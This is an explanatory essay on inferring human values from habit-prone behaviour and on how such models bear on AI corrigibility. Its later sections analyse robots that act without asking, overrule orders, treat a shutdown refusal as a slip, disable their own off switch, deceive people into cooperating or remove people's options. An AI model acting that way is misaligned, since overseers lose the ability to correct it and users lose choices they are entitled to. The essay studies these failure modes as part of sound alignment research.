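One explanation always fits. The observer can set ν = 1 and make π0 equal to the observed frequencies. The softmax part then drops out of the formula, and the model matches the person's behaviour perfectly whether they love tea or can't stand it. Other explanations fit just as well:

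| Explanation | ν | Default policy (coffee, tea, water) | Favourite drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| No habit | 0 | None | Coffee |
| The original example | 0.6 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Tea |
| Mostly habit | 0.9 | 0.569, 0.405, 0.027 | Water |
| Nothing but habit | 1 | 0.523, 0.375, 0.103 | Any |

ν could be at most about 0.65 when the observer knew the habit, but now it can be anything from 0 to 1. A limit on ν would still be informative. If water is the favourite, it must make up more than a third of the deliberate presses. Since water is only 10.3% of all presses, less than 31% of presses can then be deliberate. An observer who is sure that the person chooses at least a third of their drinks deliberately can therefore rule out water, though not coffee or tea.

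Raising the stakes no longer separates defaults from values either. It worked before because habitual presses didn't change when the brand of tea improved. If the default can change with the situation, the observer can always posit a new default for the new brand, and ν = 1 fits the behaviour again.

### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem goes well beyond the mixture formula. They describe a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases, habits and slips. In the mixture formula, it consists of π0, ν, β and the softmax rule. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) is the policy the person follows.

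Their argument starts from the fact that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. Such a planner is the general form of the ν = 1 explanation.

More observation doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. This makes the problem worse than shaping, which is the only ambiguity left when the observer knows the planner, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Watching a perfect planner in enough different environments can remove much of the ambiguity from shaping. But when the planner is unknown, the candidates still include reward functions that make opposite actions best.

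An AI that acts on such a guess has almost no guarantee of doing well. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem that for any policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose an assistant has to bring one of two drinks, each worth between −1 and 1. The largest possible loss is 2, when it brings a drink worth −1 and the other is worth 1. Tossing a coin between those two drinks loses 1 on average, and no other method can guarantee a smaller average loss.

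### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists routinely face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the thing in question. They then construct some absurd but simple explanations:

| Planner | Reward function | Can the mixture express it? |
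|---|---|---|
| Does the same thing whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Yes, with ν = 1 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Yes, with ν = 0 and infinite β |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Only if β can be negative |
| The intended planner, but pursuing the reverse of its reward function | The opposite of what the person wants | Only if β can be negative or the default can depend on values |

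The second row assumes that the person always does the same thing in the same situation. If their behaviour is partly random, a finite β works, as in the "no habit" explanation of the drinks machine.

The first three explanations are nearly as simple as possible. Every compatible pair contains enough information to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, and these three add only a few lines of code to it.

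The last pair describes a person who wants the opposite of what we think they want and is as bad as possible at getting it. Reversing both the planner and the rewards leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so we can't reliably use simplicity to distinguish this pair from the intended one.

A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Rohin Shah's survey of possible replies, doubts that such a reversal means anything, because a business owner who tries to maximise profit seems no different from one who tries to fail at maximising losses. The difference doesn't matter for predicting what the owners will do, but it does matter for an assistant that wants to do better than the owner. Such an assistant keeps the reward function and replaces the planner with a good one, so with the signs reversed it would try to bankrupt the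 business.

The mixture rules out this planner because β normally runs from 0 to infinity. Restricting β to that range assumes that people tend towards what they want, and Liu and colleagues dropped the restriction for participants who seemed to prefer worse answers. The mixture doesn't rule out the reversed reward function, which is still compatible with ν = 1.

Mindermann and Armstrong's last premise, which they offer only as a conjecture, is that the intended explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Nobody has yet found a simple way to infer values from behaviour.

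These points show that the intended explanation is complex, but behaviour is complex too. If people's wants and biases really do generate their behaviour, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain both. The three absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the intended one, because they are built from the policy. I don't think we can settle this without knowing much more about how people work, but the reversed explanation is a problem either way.

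### Bias is worse than noise

Armstrong has argued that modelling people as roughly rational, with some random error, misses the harder part of the problem, because bias is much worse than noise.

Suppose someone offers more for a box of chocolates after writing down the number 80 than after writing down 20. This could be chance if it happened once, but random error is a very poor explanation if it keeps happening. The remaining explanations are that the number distorts the person's judgement or that the person really does value chocolates more after writing down a large number. Both have to describe the same pattern in the same detail, so neither is much simpler than the other.

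A uniform default acts as noise, and the observer needs only one number, ν, to describe it, however many buttons the machine has. If 60% of presses are random slips, the observer can assume any ν from 0 to about 0.73 and still infer that tea is the favourite, because subtracting the same amount from each button's share of presses doesn't change their order.

The coffee habit acts as a bias. It has a separate probability for each button except the last, which gets whatever remains, and these probabilities can be set to imitate any set of tastes. The habit is exactly the softmax-rational policy, at β = 2, of someone who values coffee at 1.04 and the other options at 0, so the formula can't be used to tell a coffee habit from a recurring wish for coffee.

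### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People often judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they could not have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about which wants are likely and what behaviour is reasonable. One response to the problem is to give an AI the same assumptions.

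Shah suggests a few assumptions, such as treating regret as a bad sign. If the person groans whenever coffee comes out of the machine, the observer can count the button press as a mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that people get better at pursuing what they want, which also excludes someone who reliably pursues the opposite of what they want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) instead studies whether people can learn to express preferences in the way a model assumes.

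The assumptions are hard to choose. One commenter on Shah's survey suggests that people infer each other's goals so well because their brains are similar enough to simulate one another, and that they have more trouble with people whose minds work differently. If so, much of what an AI needs may be hard to write down. Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, objects that describing people as imperfectly rational gives no guidance on how to separate the "good" part of their decisions from the "bad" part.

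In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a more systematic assumption called resource rationality. On this view, many apparent mistakes are sensible ways to save time and effort, and habits reduce the effort of planning. The assumption makes it very implausible that a person would carefully work out the worst action, since they would be putting in effort to lose reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may therefore avoid the problem that makes the simplicity assumption fail.

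Assuming that a habit is a sensible way to save effort works less well when the original reasons for the habit no longer hold. The tea drinker gets an average reward of 0.1 from following the habit and 0.787 from weighing the options. If the habit is sensible, avoiding the effort of thinking must be worth at least 0.687 per drink to this person. An observer who finds that implausible will conclude that the person doesn't want tea very much. But the person may have got used to pressing the coffee button during the winter when the tea button was broken.

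### Learning biases from known rewards

Another way out is to compare the person's own choices with their errands for visitors, assuming that they are equally prone to habit in both:

| Goal | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch coffee | 0.795 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Fetch tea | 0.523 | 0.375 | 0.103 |
| Fetch water | 0.523 | 0.103 | 0.375 |
| Own drink | 0.523 | 0.375 | 0.103 |

The last row matches the second, so the person wants tea. The observer needs to know only that the same planner applies in every row, not what π0, ν or β are.

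Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this idea in simulation in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They generated 14 × 14 mazes, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some simulated walkers planned perfectly, while others looked only a few steps ahead, were tempted by nearby rewards, or misjudged the chance of slipping. Each kind also had a noisy version that chose by the softmax rule, which made twelve kinds in all.

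The researchers used a neural network to model the planner. In one method, they trained it on 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000. In a second method, without known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the walker's behaviour. They scored each method by how much real reward an ideal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

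| Method | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the walker is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the walker follows the softmax rule | 79.7% |
| Start from an optimal planner, then adjust | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Adjust planner and rewards together from a random start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. Without known rewards or a sensible starting point, the inferred rewards were almost worthless. In an interview with Filan, Shah said known rewards helped much less than he had expected, compared with merely assuming the walker was close to optimal.

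The network also introduced its own errors. For a walker who planned perfectly, an exact planning calculation earned 98.1% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases.

That conclusion holds mainly for walkers who made no random errors. The exact calculation beat the network on all six of these, including the five with biases. But it scored only 8.7% on the walker whose sole flaw was softmax noise, and averaged 71.9% across all twelve walkers. This is weak evidence that noise is worse than bias, because success depended mostly on identifying the best square, and a walker who takes a strange route to that square still reveals it. The exact calculation also assumed a perfect planner, and changing it to allow for random error would be fairly easy.

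All the walkers were simulated, and each kept the same bias in every maze. Shah and colleagues call this consistency a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a method that can handle many kinds of suboptimal behaviour, but it still needs examples with known rewards from the same kind of behaviour.

Such examples are hard to get from real people. Filan mentions a trick from economics, paying participants in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to someone who maximises expected reward. The observer then knows the reward, but only for choices about lottery tickets.

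### Good predictions from wrong values

The method that started at random in Shah and colleagues' experiment inferred useless rewards, but it was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves. The network trained on known rewards managed 62.0%, and the exact calculation, which had inferred the rewards almost perfectly, managed only 25.7%. (Several moves are often equally good, which makes high accuracy difficult.)

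Steinhardt and Evans had warned about this gap in an essay on misspecified models. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but a slightly wrong account of how the person pursues it could easily do worse. A researcher who chose the more accurate model would then infer the wrong values.

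They also simulated inferences about Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and leaves it until the last one. After six days, a model that allowed only for softmax errors assigned a very high probability to the hypothesis that finishing mattered less to her than avoiding the work. When she finished on the ninth day, the model treated all her behaviour as random error, and its estimate returned almost to its initial value. A model that also allowed for a pull towards immediate rewards never assigned a high probability to the hypothesis that she didn't care about finishing.

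This supports including the right kind of mistake in the model, but it also shows the risk in doing so, because an observer who includes temptation and leaves out forgetfulness will still misread someone who keeps resetting their password. Steinhardt and Evans point out that the person's knowledge matters too. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will think they wanted a walk.

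### Reports and brains

What a person says is often the simplest evidence about a slip, but using it requires the further assumption that people's words tend to reflect what they want. If someone presses coffee and says "I meant to press tea", most of us would believe them. In Mindermann and Armstrong's framework, however, speech is more behaviour, and any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces those words.

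Shah proposes assuming that what we infer from people's words should mostly agree with what we infer from their actions, with rules for when the two disagree. This seems reasonable for slips. It is harder to apply to someone who says they want to lose weight and orders a donut, because that disagreement is what we want to explain. People's accounts of their own values also change with things as trivial as question order.

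Looking inside the brain might show directly whether an action came from habit. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a pilot who hits back by reflex when attacked. An algorithm given only the blow as data can't determine what happened in his head beforehand, so whoever decides how it classifies the action also decides whether the action reveals his values. Brain recordings would provide some evidence. If they showed two distinct processes at the drinks machine, ν = 1 would become much less plausible.

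Brain scans wouldn't show which process holds the person's values. In a discussion with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a function to pick out the beliefs, preferences and biases in it. Someone has to supply that function, because neurons aren't labelled as any of these. Brain scans can therefore help us identify habits once we have agreed what counts as a habit.

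### One person, two sets of wants

All these replies assume that the person has a true reward function for the observer to find. In *Humans aren't agents*, Charlie Steiner argues that there isn't one. We can describe a thermostat as wanting the whole house to be warm. But if someone blocks the vents to the upstairs rooms, the thermostat does nothing to compensate and now seems to want only the downstairs to be warm, and there is no further fact about which it really wanted.

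Steiner thinks something similar is true of people. Among wild plants, he would behave like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. Given Doritos, he would eat those instead. We can widen the description to "wants food that tastes good", but that would also fail if he were given a strong enough drug. Each description fits his behaviour in some surroundings, and none has a better claim than the others to be his true values.

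In the mixture model, the person who gave up coffee presses water out of habit 60% of the time and otherwise tends to choose coffee. Like the coffee habit, the water habit could equally be a softmax-rational policy, so the same behaviour could come from two agents taking turns, one wanting water and the other coffee. We would infer that the person values coffee if we called the first agent the default and the second rational, and water if we swapped the labels. The formula fits the behaviour equally well either way, so the choice of label is partly a judgement about which wants should count as the person's values.

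Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the reward function itself. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, which can't always be compared on one scale. Someone might have to choose between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom, and find neither better. An observer using softmax would treat the two options as equally valuable. But if they were, adding a small sum of money to one should make the person prefer it, and it may not. The observer might then conclude that the person doesn't care about money.

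They suggest modelling a decision in stages instead. The person first judges the options by each of their values, then weighs these judgements against each other where possible, and then decides. Experience can turn any of the stages into a habit, but we can still interpret the habit in terms of the person's values. This model handles the water habit better than the mixture does, because it can explain the habit by the person's wish to sleep well. But its greater freedom also gives it even more ways to explain the same presses.

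Defenders of the mixture can concede much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values, and choosing a drink is usually one of those tasks. Describing people as wanting things is also useful without a perfect account of the mind. As one commenter replied to Steiner, we can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat a random opponent at chess because he wants to win, though we couldn't predict his moves.

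They can also look for evidence beyond that behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people's values have a rational structure, so an AI could infer some values from others. If the person who gave up coffee has also bought thick curtains and stopped looking at their phone in bed, they probably value sleep, and the water habit fits that value better than the craving does.

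This would persuade most people to stock the machine with water. But it relies on already knowing how to interpret the curtains, and on the view that a person's values should be consistent with each other. Someone could also ask the person directly, but the person might answer differently after a bad night than in front of the machine.

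## What the model leads an AI assistant to do

The theatregoer can limit the damage from her booking assistant's mistake by telling it to cancel the lottery ticket. Whether it cancels depends on how it interprets the instruction. An assistant that models people as acting partly by default can always explain an instruction it disagrees with by assuming the person wasn't thinking.

Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or shut it down, a definition that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes from earlier work by Soares and colleagues. A model of human error can make a system more or less corrigible, depending on the amount and kind of error it assumes.

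### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action but does not know the action's value to the person it serves. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's only aim is to maximise the person's reward.

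Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 on average. If the person knows what the action is worth and judges perfectly, they stop it whenever it would do harm, so letting the person decide is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The robot gains 1.8 on average by leaving its off switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and gains if it thinks the action could be good or bad. The gain is the smaller of the expected benefit (here 2.8) and the expected harm (1.8). A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by deferring, and has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake.

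For waiting to be better than both acting and being switched off, the person's answer also has to depend on what the action is worth. If it doesn't, the value of waiting is some average of the values of those two options, which can't exceed the higher one. The mixture formula gives this result at ν = 1, when every answer comes from a default that ignores the action's value.

### Answers given without thinking

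Between these extremes, the person judges perfectly with probability 1 − ν and otherwise gives a default answer. The default could be a random press, a "yes" from someone who accepts every pop-up window, or a "no" from someone who closes them all. The table shows the value of waiting in each case and the ν above which the robot does better by acting at once. The last column is for a more confident robot, which puts the chance of harm at 5% instead of 30%.

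| Default answer | Value of waiting | Waiting stops paying above | More confident robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.8 − 2.3ν | ν = 0.78 | ν = 0.15 |
| Always yes | 2.8 − 1.8ν | Never | Never |
| Always no | 2.8(1 − ν) | ν = 0.64 | ν = 0.08 |

If B is the action's expected benefit and H its expected harm, the robot stops deferring once the share of default answers exceeds 2H / (B + H) if those answers are random, or H / B if they are always no. Both limits shrink as the robot becomes surer that the action is good. The confident robot stops deferring to someone who says no out of habit 8% of the time.

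A person who automatically says "yes" never gives the robot a reason to bypass them, because their approval only lets the robot do what it would have done anyway. But the robot's willingness to ask then doesn't show that anyone is supervising it, since at ν = 1 the person approves every harmful action.

Softmax errors are less of a problem here. At β = 2, someone weighing the options would approve an action worth −6 about six times in a million. Without lapses, waiting is worthwhile for any β above about 0.09. Multiplying both outcomes by a thousand would make such errors even rarer but would not change the limits in the table.

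Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse softmax errors for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

σ² × (average slope of approval) − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope is how much the probability of approval rises as the action becomes more valuable. A correction is an answer that overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the expected loss if corrections were random. A default policy that ignores the action's value has a slope of zero, so the mixture formula multiplies the first term by 1 − ν.

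*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of softmax errors and normally distributed beliefs, which it describes as typically unrealistic. It proves that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

A robot should sometimes ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. The car is fairly sure what to do and the toddler has poor judgement, and both are reasons to keep driving.

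The robot acts on its estimate of ν, which may be wrong. Suppose default answers are random and the robot puts the chance of harm at 30%. If the true ν is 0.1 but the robot estimates 0.8, it acts without asking and loses 1.57 on average compared with waiting. If the true ν is 0.8 but the robot estimates 0.1, it asks when it shouldn't and loses only 0.04.

This seems a good reason to guess low only if the robot is unsure of itself or its confidence is unjustified. For the more confident robot, the same two mistakes lead to losses of 0.10 and 1.34. The possibility of unjustified confidence is one of the main reasons to have an off switch.

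Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

The game also leaves out other ways for the robot to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, find out what the action is worth, and then decide for itself.

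### Orders that the robot overrules

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question to a series of orders. It compares a robot that does whatever the person says with one that treats each order as evidence of what the person wants, and then takes the action that is best by its estimate. With a correct model, the best robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better unless the person is perfectly rational.

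Suppose the person with the coffee habit orders drinks from an office robot, making the same choices as they would at the buttons. The robot is given π0, β and ν, and starts with equal probabilities that the person wants each of the three drinks. If the person orders coffee and then tea, the robot's probability that they want tea is 0.59. If they then order coffee, it falls only to 0.52, so the robot still brings tea. In the long run, the robot brings this person tea every time, whereas a robot that always brought what they ordered would bring tea 37.5% of the time.

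The person who has given up coffee would fare much worse. Their orders follow the same pattern with different drinks, so the robot would eventually bring them coffee every time, even when they asked for water. The obedient robot would bring water slightly more than half the time. Peysakhovich made a similar argument about offering donuts to dieters, but this person has explicitly asked for something other than coffee.

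Milli and colleagues tested the effects of wrong models in simulations with ten actions per round, each described by ten features that the person might care about. Robots whose models left out some of these features disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than the obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more and still did better than the obedient robot, so Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards a more complex model.

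Sleep is the missing feature for the person who gave up coffee, but adding it would not be enough if the robot still treated habitual orders for water as uninformative.

A wrong β doesn't change the behaviour of a robot that uses the best-fitting preferences and ignores its prior, because the error only rescales the robot's estimates. Milli and colleagues prove this and suggest that such a robot may be safer than the theoretically optimal one, whose behaviour does depend on β. A wrong ν can still change what the robot does, as the theatre example showed.

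They also describe a way for the robot to notice that it is missing a feature. The preferences that best fit a single order normally make that order the right choice. The robot therefore obeys for the first ten rounds and checks how often its estimate from each order alone would have agreed with that order. If the rate is clearly below 100%, a feature is probably missing, and the robot keeps obeying.

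In the simulations, this check helped robots with missing features and didn't harm the others. But it wouldn't reveal a habit, because a liking for coffee is enough to explain a first order of coffee.

### Treating a refusal as a slip

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programmer's mistake in describing the possible reward functions can remove a system's incentive to follow shutdown commands. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for an assistance game.) The incentive depends on the system learning something from the command about which actions are valuable.

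The mixture formula can make such a mistake harder to notice. Suppose a programming error makes the robot in the off-switch game estimate the chance of harm at 1% when it is really 30%, and the person says no. If the robot assumes that people never err, it must conclude that the action is harmful.

If the robot assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, one answer can multiply the odds of harm by at most 19. After a refusal, its probability of harm rises only to 16%, and the action still looks worth 2.4 on average. It concludes that the refusal was probably a slip. With these numbers, any robot that starts with a probability of harm below about 3.4% would prefer to act even after a refusal.

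Carey argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly, rather than that a whole prior distribution or reward function is correct. In the abstract, Carey also mentions difficulties with simple ways of doing this. The drawback is that a module that always obeyed the switch would also obey the toddler in the example.

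People can also approve a harmful action after careful thought because they misunderstand what the AI did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was in front of the ball but not grasping it. Neither ν nor β captures this mistake well, because the mistake depends on how the action looks, which the AI can influence.

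Lang and Forré propose modelling what the person believes the AI has done, and treating the feedback as a judgement of that. The evaluators' approval would then count in favour of grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it. Their work is theoretical, and they acknowledge that nobody can describe people's beliefs exactly.

### Helping without guessing the goal

The robots discussed so far try to work out what the person wants, as the AssistanceZero assistant did with house plans. A single action may not reveal this, even if people choose almost perfectly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses cases where an action is among the best for two different goals. For example, someone who presses tea might want tea in particular or any hot drink. If the two goals are equally likely at first, and people who want any hot drink pick at random between two equally good ones, one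 press raises the probability that the person wants tea in particular to only two thirds.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) avoid the problem with an AI that tries to keep as many of the person's possible goals achievable as it can, instead of inferring which goal the person has.

A goal, g, is a set of situations the person would like to reach, with a reward U of 1 for reaching one and 0 otherwise. Three linked equations then describe the person. In slightly simplified notation, they are

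Q(s, g, a) = E_others min_robot E[U(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)],

π(s, g) = νπ0(s, g) + (1 − ν) softmax(βQ(s, g, ·)),

V(s, g) = Σ_a π(a | s, g) Q(s, g, a).

The first equation gives the value the person assigns to action a. They average over what they expect other people to do, and assume the robot will do the worst thing it hasn't publicly ruled out. Here s′ is the next situation. The second equation is the mixture formula, with a separate policy for each goal. The third averages the action values over what the person will actually do, including out of habit, and the first equation uses the result at the previous step.

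Heitzig and Potham include the assumption that people expect the worst of the robot in order to give it a reason to make commitments, not to describe people realistically. Each action the robot rules out makes the person's estimates less pessimistic.

The robot then calculates its own estimate of the probability that the person would reach each goal, using its planned behaviour instead of the worst case. It combines these probabilities into a measure of power in bits:

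power = log₂ Σ_g V(g)^ζ.

Someone who can reliably reach any of k goals has log₂ k bits. The parameter ζ is greater than 1, which favours a few dependable options over many doubtful ones.

Suppose the robot can do either of two tasks, A or B. It can do A at once, or offer two buttons, with or without labels that commit it to a task. With β = 2, ζ = 2 and a uniform default, the formula gives these results:

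| What the robot does | Chance of A if the person wants A | Chance of B if the person wants B | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does A at once | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers unlabelled buttons | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Offers labelled buttons, ν = 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Offers labelled buttons, ν = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Offers labelled buttons, ν = 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.23 |

The robot labels the buttons if it thinks the person will use them well, which is desirable. But if it estimates ν at more than about 0.46, it does A without asking. As in the off-switch game, the robot stops letting people decide once it expects them to answer automatically often enough.

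When several people are involved, the measure gives extra weight to those with little power. At Heitzig and Potham's preferred setting, if two people each have one bit of power, no gain in one person's power can make up for reducing the other's to zero.

### How many options to offer

The softmax part of the model implies that people can have too much choice. Suppose a menu has k options, each of which achieves a different goal, and the person never acts by default. They pick the option they want with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), so their power is

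log₂ k + ζ log₂ e^β − ζ log₂(e^β + k − 1).

Adding an option helps as long as the first term grows faster than the last one. The two balance when 1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), which gives

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

At β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about six options and provides 1.1 bits of power. If 20% of choices come from a uniform default, six is still the best number, but the power falls to 0.65 bits, about as much as a two-item menu provides when no choices come from the default.

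The best size is very sensitive to β. With ζ still at 2, it is about two options at β = 1, 19 at β = 3 and 147 at β = 5. It also depends on softmax's assumption that every option is distinct, which the red and blue bus example showed to be unreliable.

### Asking again before obeying

Heitzig and Potham also derive how many times the robot should ask for confirmation. The person wants A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The robot commits to acting once the person has given an order and confirmed it a set number of times. If the answers conflict, the robot and the person start again. The person's discount factor is 0.99 per answer, and the robot considers only the person's present power.

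In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham published a revised theory that also counts the delay caused by questions in the successful round. The table shows the discounted chance that the person gets what they want under each version of the theory.

| Confirmations | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 0.984 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.958 |
| 3 | 0.980 | 0.941 |

The robot therefore responds with a question twice in the 2025 version and once in the 2026 version. The first question brings the biggest improvement in both versions. The robot eventually obeys because the person could never reach their goal if it kept asking.

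The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but one mistake can make another more likely. For example, someone who asks to delete the wrong file may also confirm the deletion. Rewording the second question, or pausing before asking it, might help more than repeating the first.

### Norms, dangerous options and the robot's own switches

The 2025 paper argues that the robot would follow useful social norms. For example, where people drive on the right, a robot that drove on the left would cause crashes and reduce people's power.

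On a road with one other driver, a robot can drive on either side as long as it commits to one. But if the other driver keeps right out of habit, committing to the right prevents more crashes. The default policy therefore gives the robot a reason to adopt people's conventions even if it doesn't know what anyone wants.

The argument about self-harm concerns a pill that would put someone in a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases the person's power, because it makes one more goal available. Taking it ends nearly all their power. Let p be the chance per step that the person takes the pill, γ the robot's discount factor, and x the sum inside the power formula without the pill. If v is what the pill adds to this sum, the robot provides the pill only if, approximately,

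p < ((1 − γ) / γ) × v / x².

With γ = 0.99 and x = 100, p has to be below about v in a million, and v is less than 1.

Lapses make this condition almost impossible to meet, because they give even a terrible action a minimum probability. If a person slips on 1% of steps and then picks at random from 1,000 actions, the chance of taking the pill by accident is 1 in 100,000 per step, which is already too high. For the same reason, a robot with this model would hide the kitchen knives. To avoid this, the modeller would need a default policy that reflects how rarely people pick up dangerous things by mistake.

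The robot's reason for withholding the pill is also unusual, because it is concerned only about the loss of future options, not about suffering. It would therefore be wary of other choices that people can't reverse, including some that they make deliberately and never regret, such as emigrating for good.

The same reasoning applies to the robot's own switches. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from being switched off that its action was harmful. Heitzig and Potham's robot doesn't learn about goals, so being switched off mainly means that people lose its help. It will usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it.

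In a simulation in the 2026 paper, the person's baseline power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the pause button on if it expects a press on fewer than about 1 in 11 steps, and otherwise disables both buttons. Accidental presses count too, so a higher estimate of ν makes the robot less likely to leave the pause button on.

### A locked door

The 2025 paper includes one experiment, in a small simulated grid shared by a person and a robot. A locked door separates the person from part of the grid, and only the robot can open the door. The robot treats every open square as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing which square the person wanted to reach.

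The experiment shows that the objective can produce a helpful sequence of actions. But it was an easy case, because opening the door gave access to more squares without closing off any others. The experiment did not test the objective with real people, a conflict between present and future power, or a wrong estimate of ν. Heitzig and Potham did not report how a robot with a different objective would behave in the same grid.

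The 2026 paper has no experiments and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper. It includes the mixture only as an optional example. Its formal results use softmax choices, uniformly random errors, perfect rationality or fixed chances of pressing a button, none of which includes a habit.

The menu formula is unchanged, and the results on confirmation, commitments and the two buttons remain in revised form. Heitzig and Potham now present norm-following and withholding means of self-harm as hypotheses, without formal analysis.

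### Teaching people or limiting them

In both papers, Heitzig and Potham note that if β varies between situations, the robot has an incentive to bring about situations where people choose more carefully. They expect it to share information and teach people useful skills. But it could also improve people's choices by giving them fewer options.

Suppose the robot manages the drinks machine and considers coffee, tea and water as the person's possible goals. With the original numbers and ζ = 2, someone who wants coffee gets it with probability 0.795, and someone who wants tea or water gets it with probability 0.375.

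| Change to the machine or the person | Power (bits) |
|---|---|
| None (ν = 0.6) | −0.13 |
| Remove the tea and water buttons | 0 |
| Help the person to reduce ν to 0.2 | 0.55 |

Breaking the habit is the best result. If the robot can't do that, it increases the person's measured power by leaving them only coffee, even though they want tea. The revised formula in the 2026 paper ranks the three cases in the same order.

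The result also depends on ζ. At ζ = 1.5, the robot would keep all three buttons because it would put less weight on reliability. Heitzig and Potham consider 2 a natural choice on mathematical grounds, but in this example it leads the robot to keep fewer buttons.

The robot may also mislead people. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of reaching their goal. If only one cooperates, the cooperator has a 1/3 chance and the other person is certain to succeed. If neither cooperates, each has a 1/6 chance.

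A person who expects the other person not to cooperate does better by cooperating. The robot can therefore get both to cooperate by making each believe that the other won't. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for differences between how people expect each other to behave and how they actually behave.

### Convenient estimates

With the drinks machine, the robot removes the buttons if it estimates ν at 0.6 but leaves them if it estimates 0.5, because the two options are equally good at about 0.52. Both estimates can fit the same record of presses. A robot, or a company training one, could therefore choose whichever estimate justified the decision it preferred, and its predictions of what people do would look no worse.

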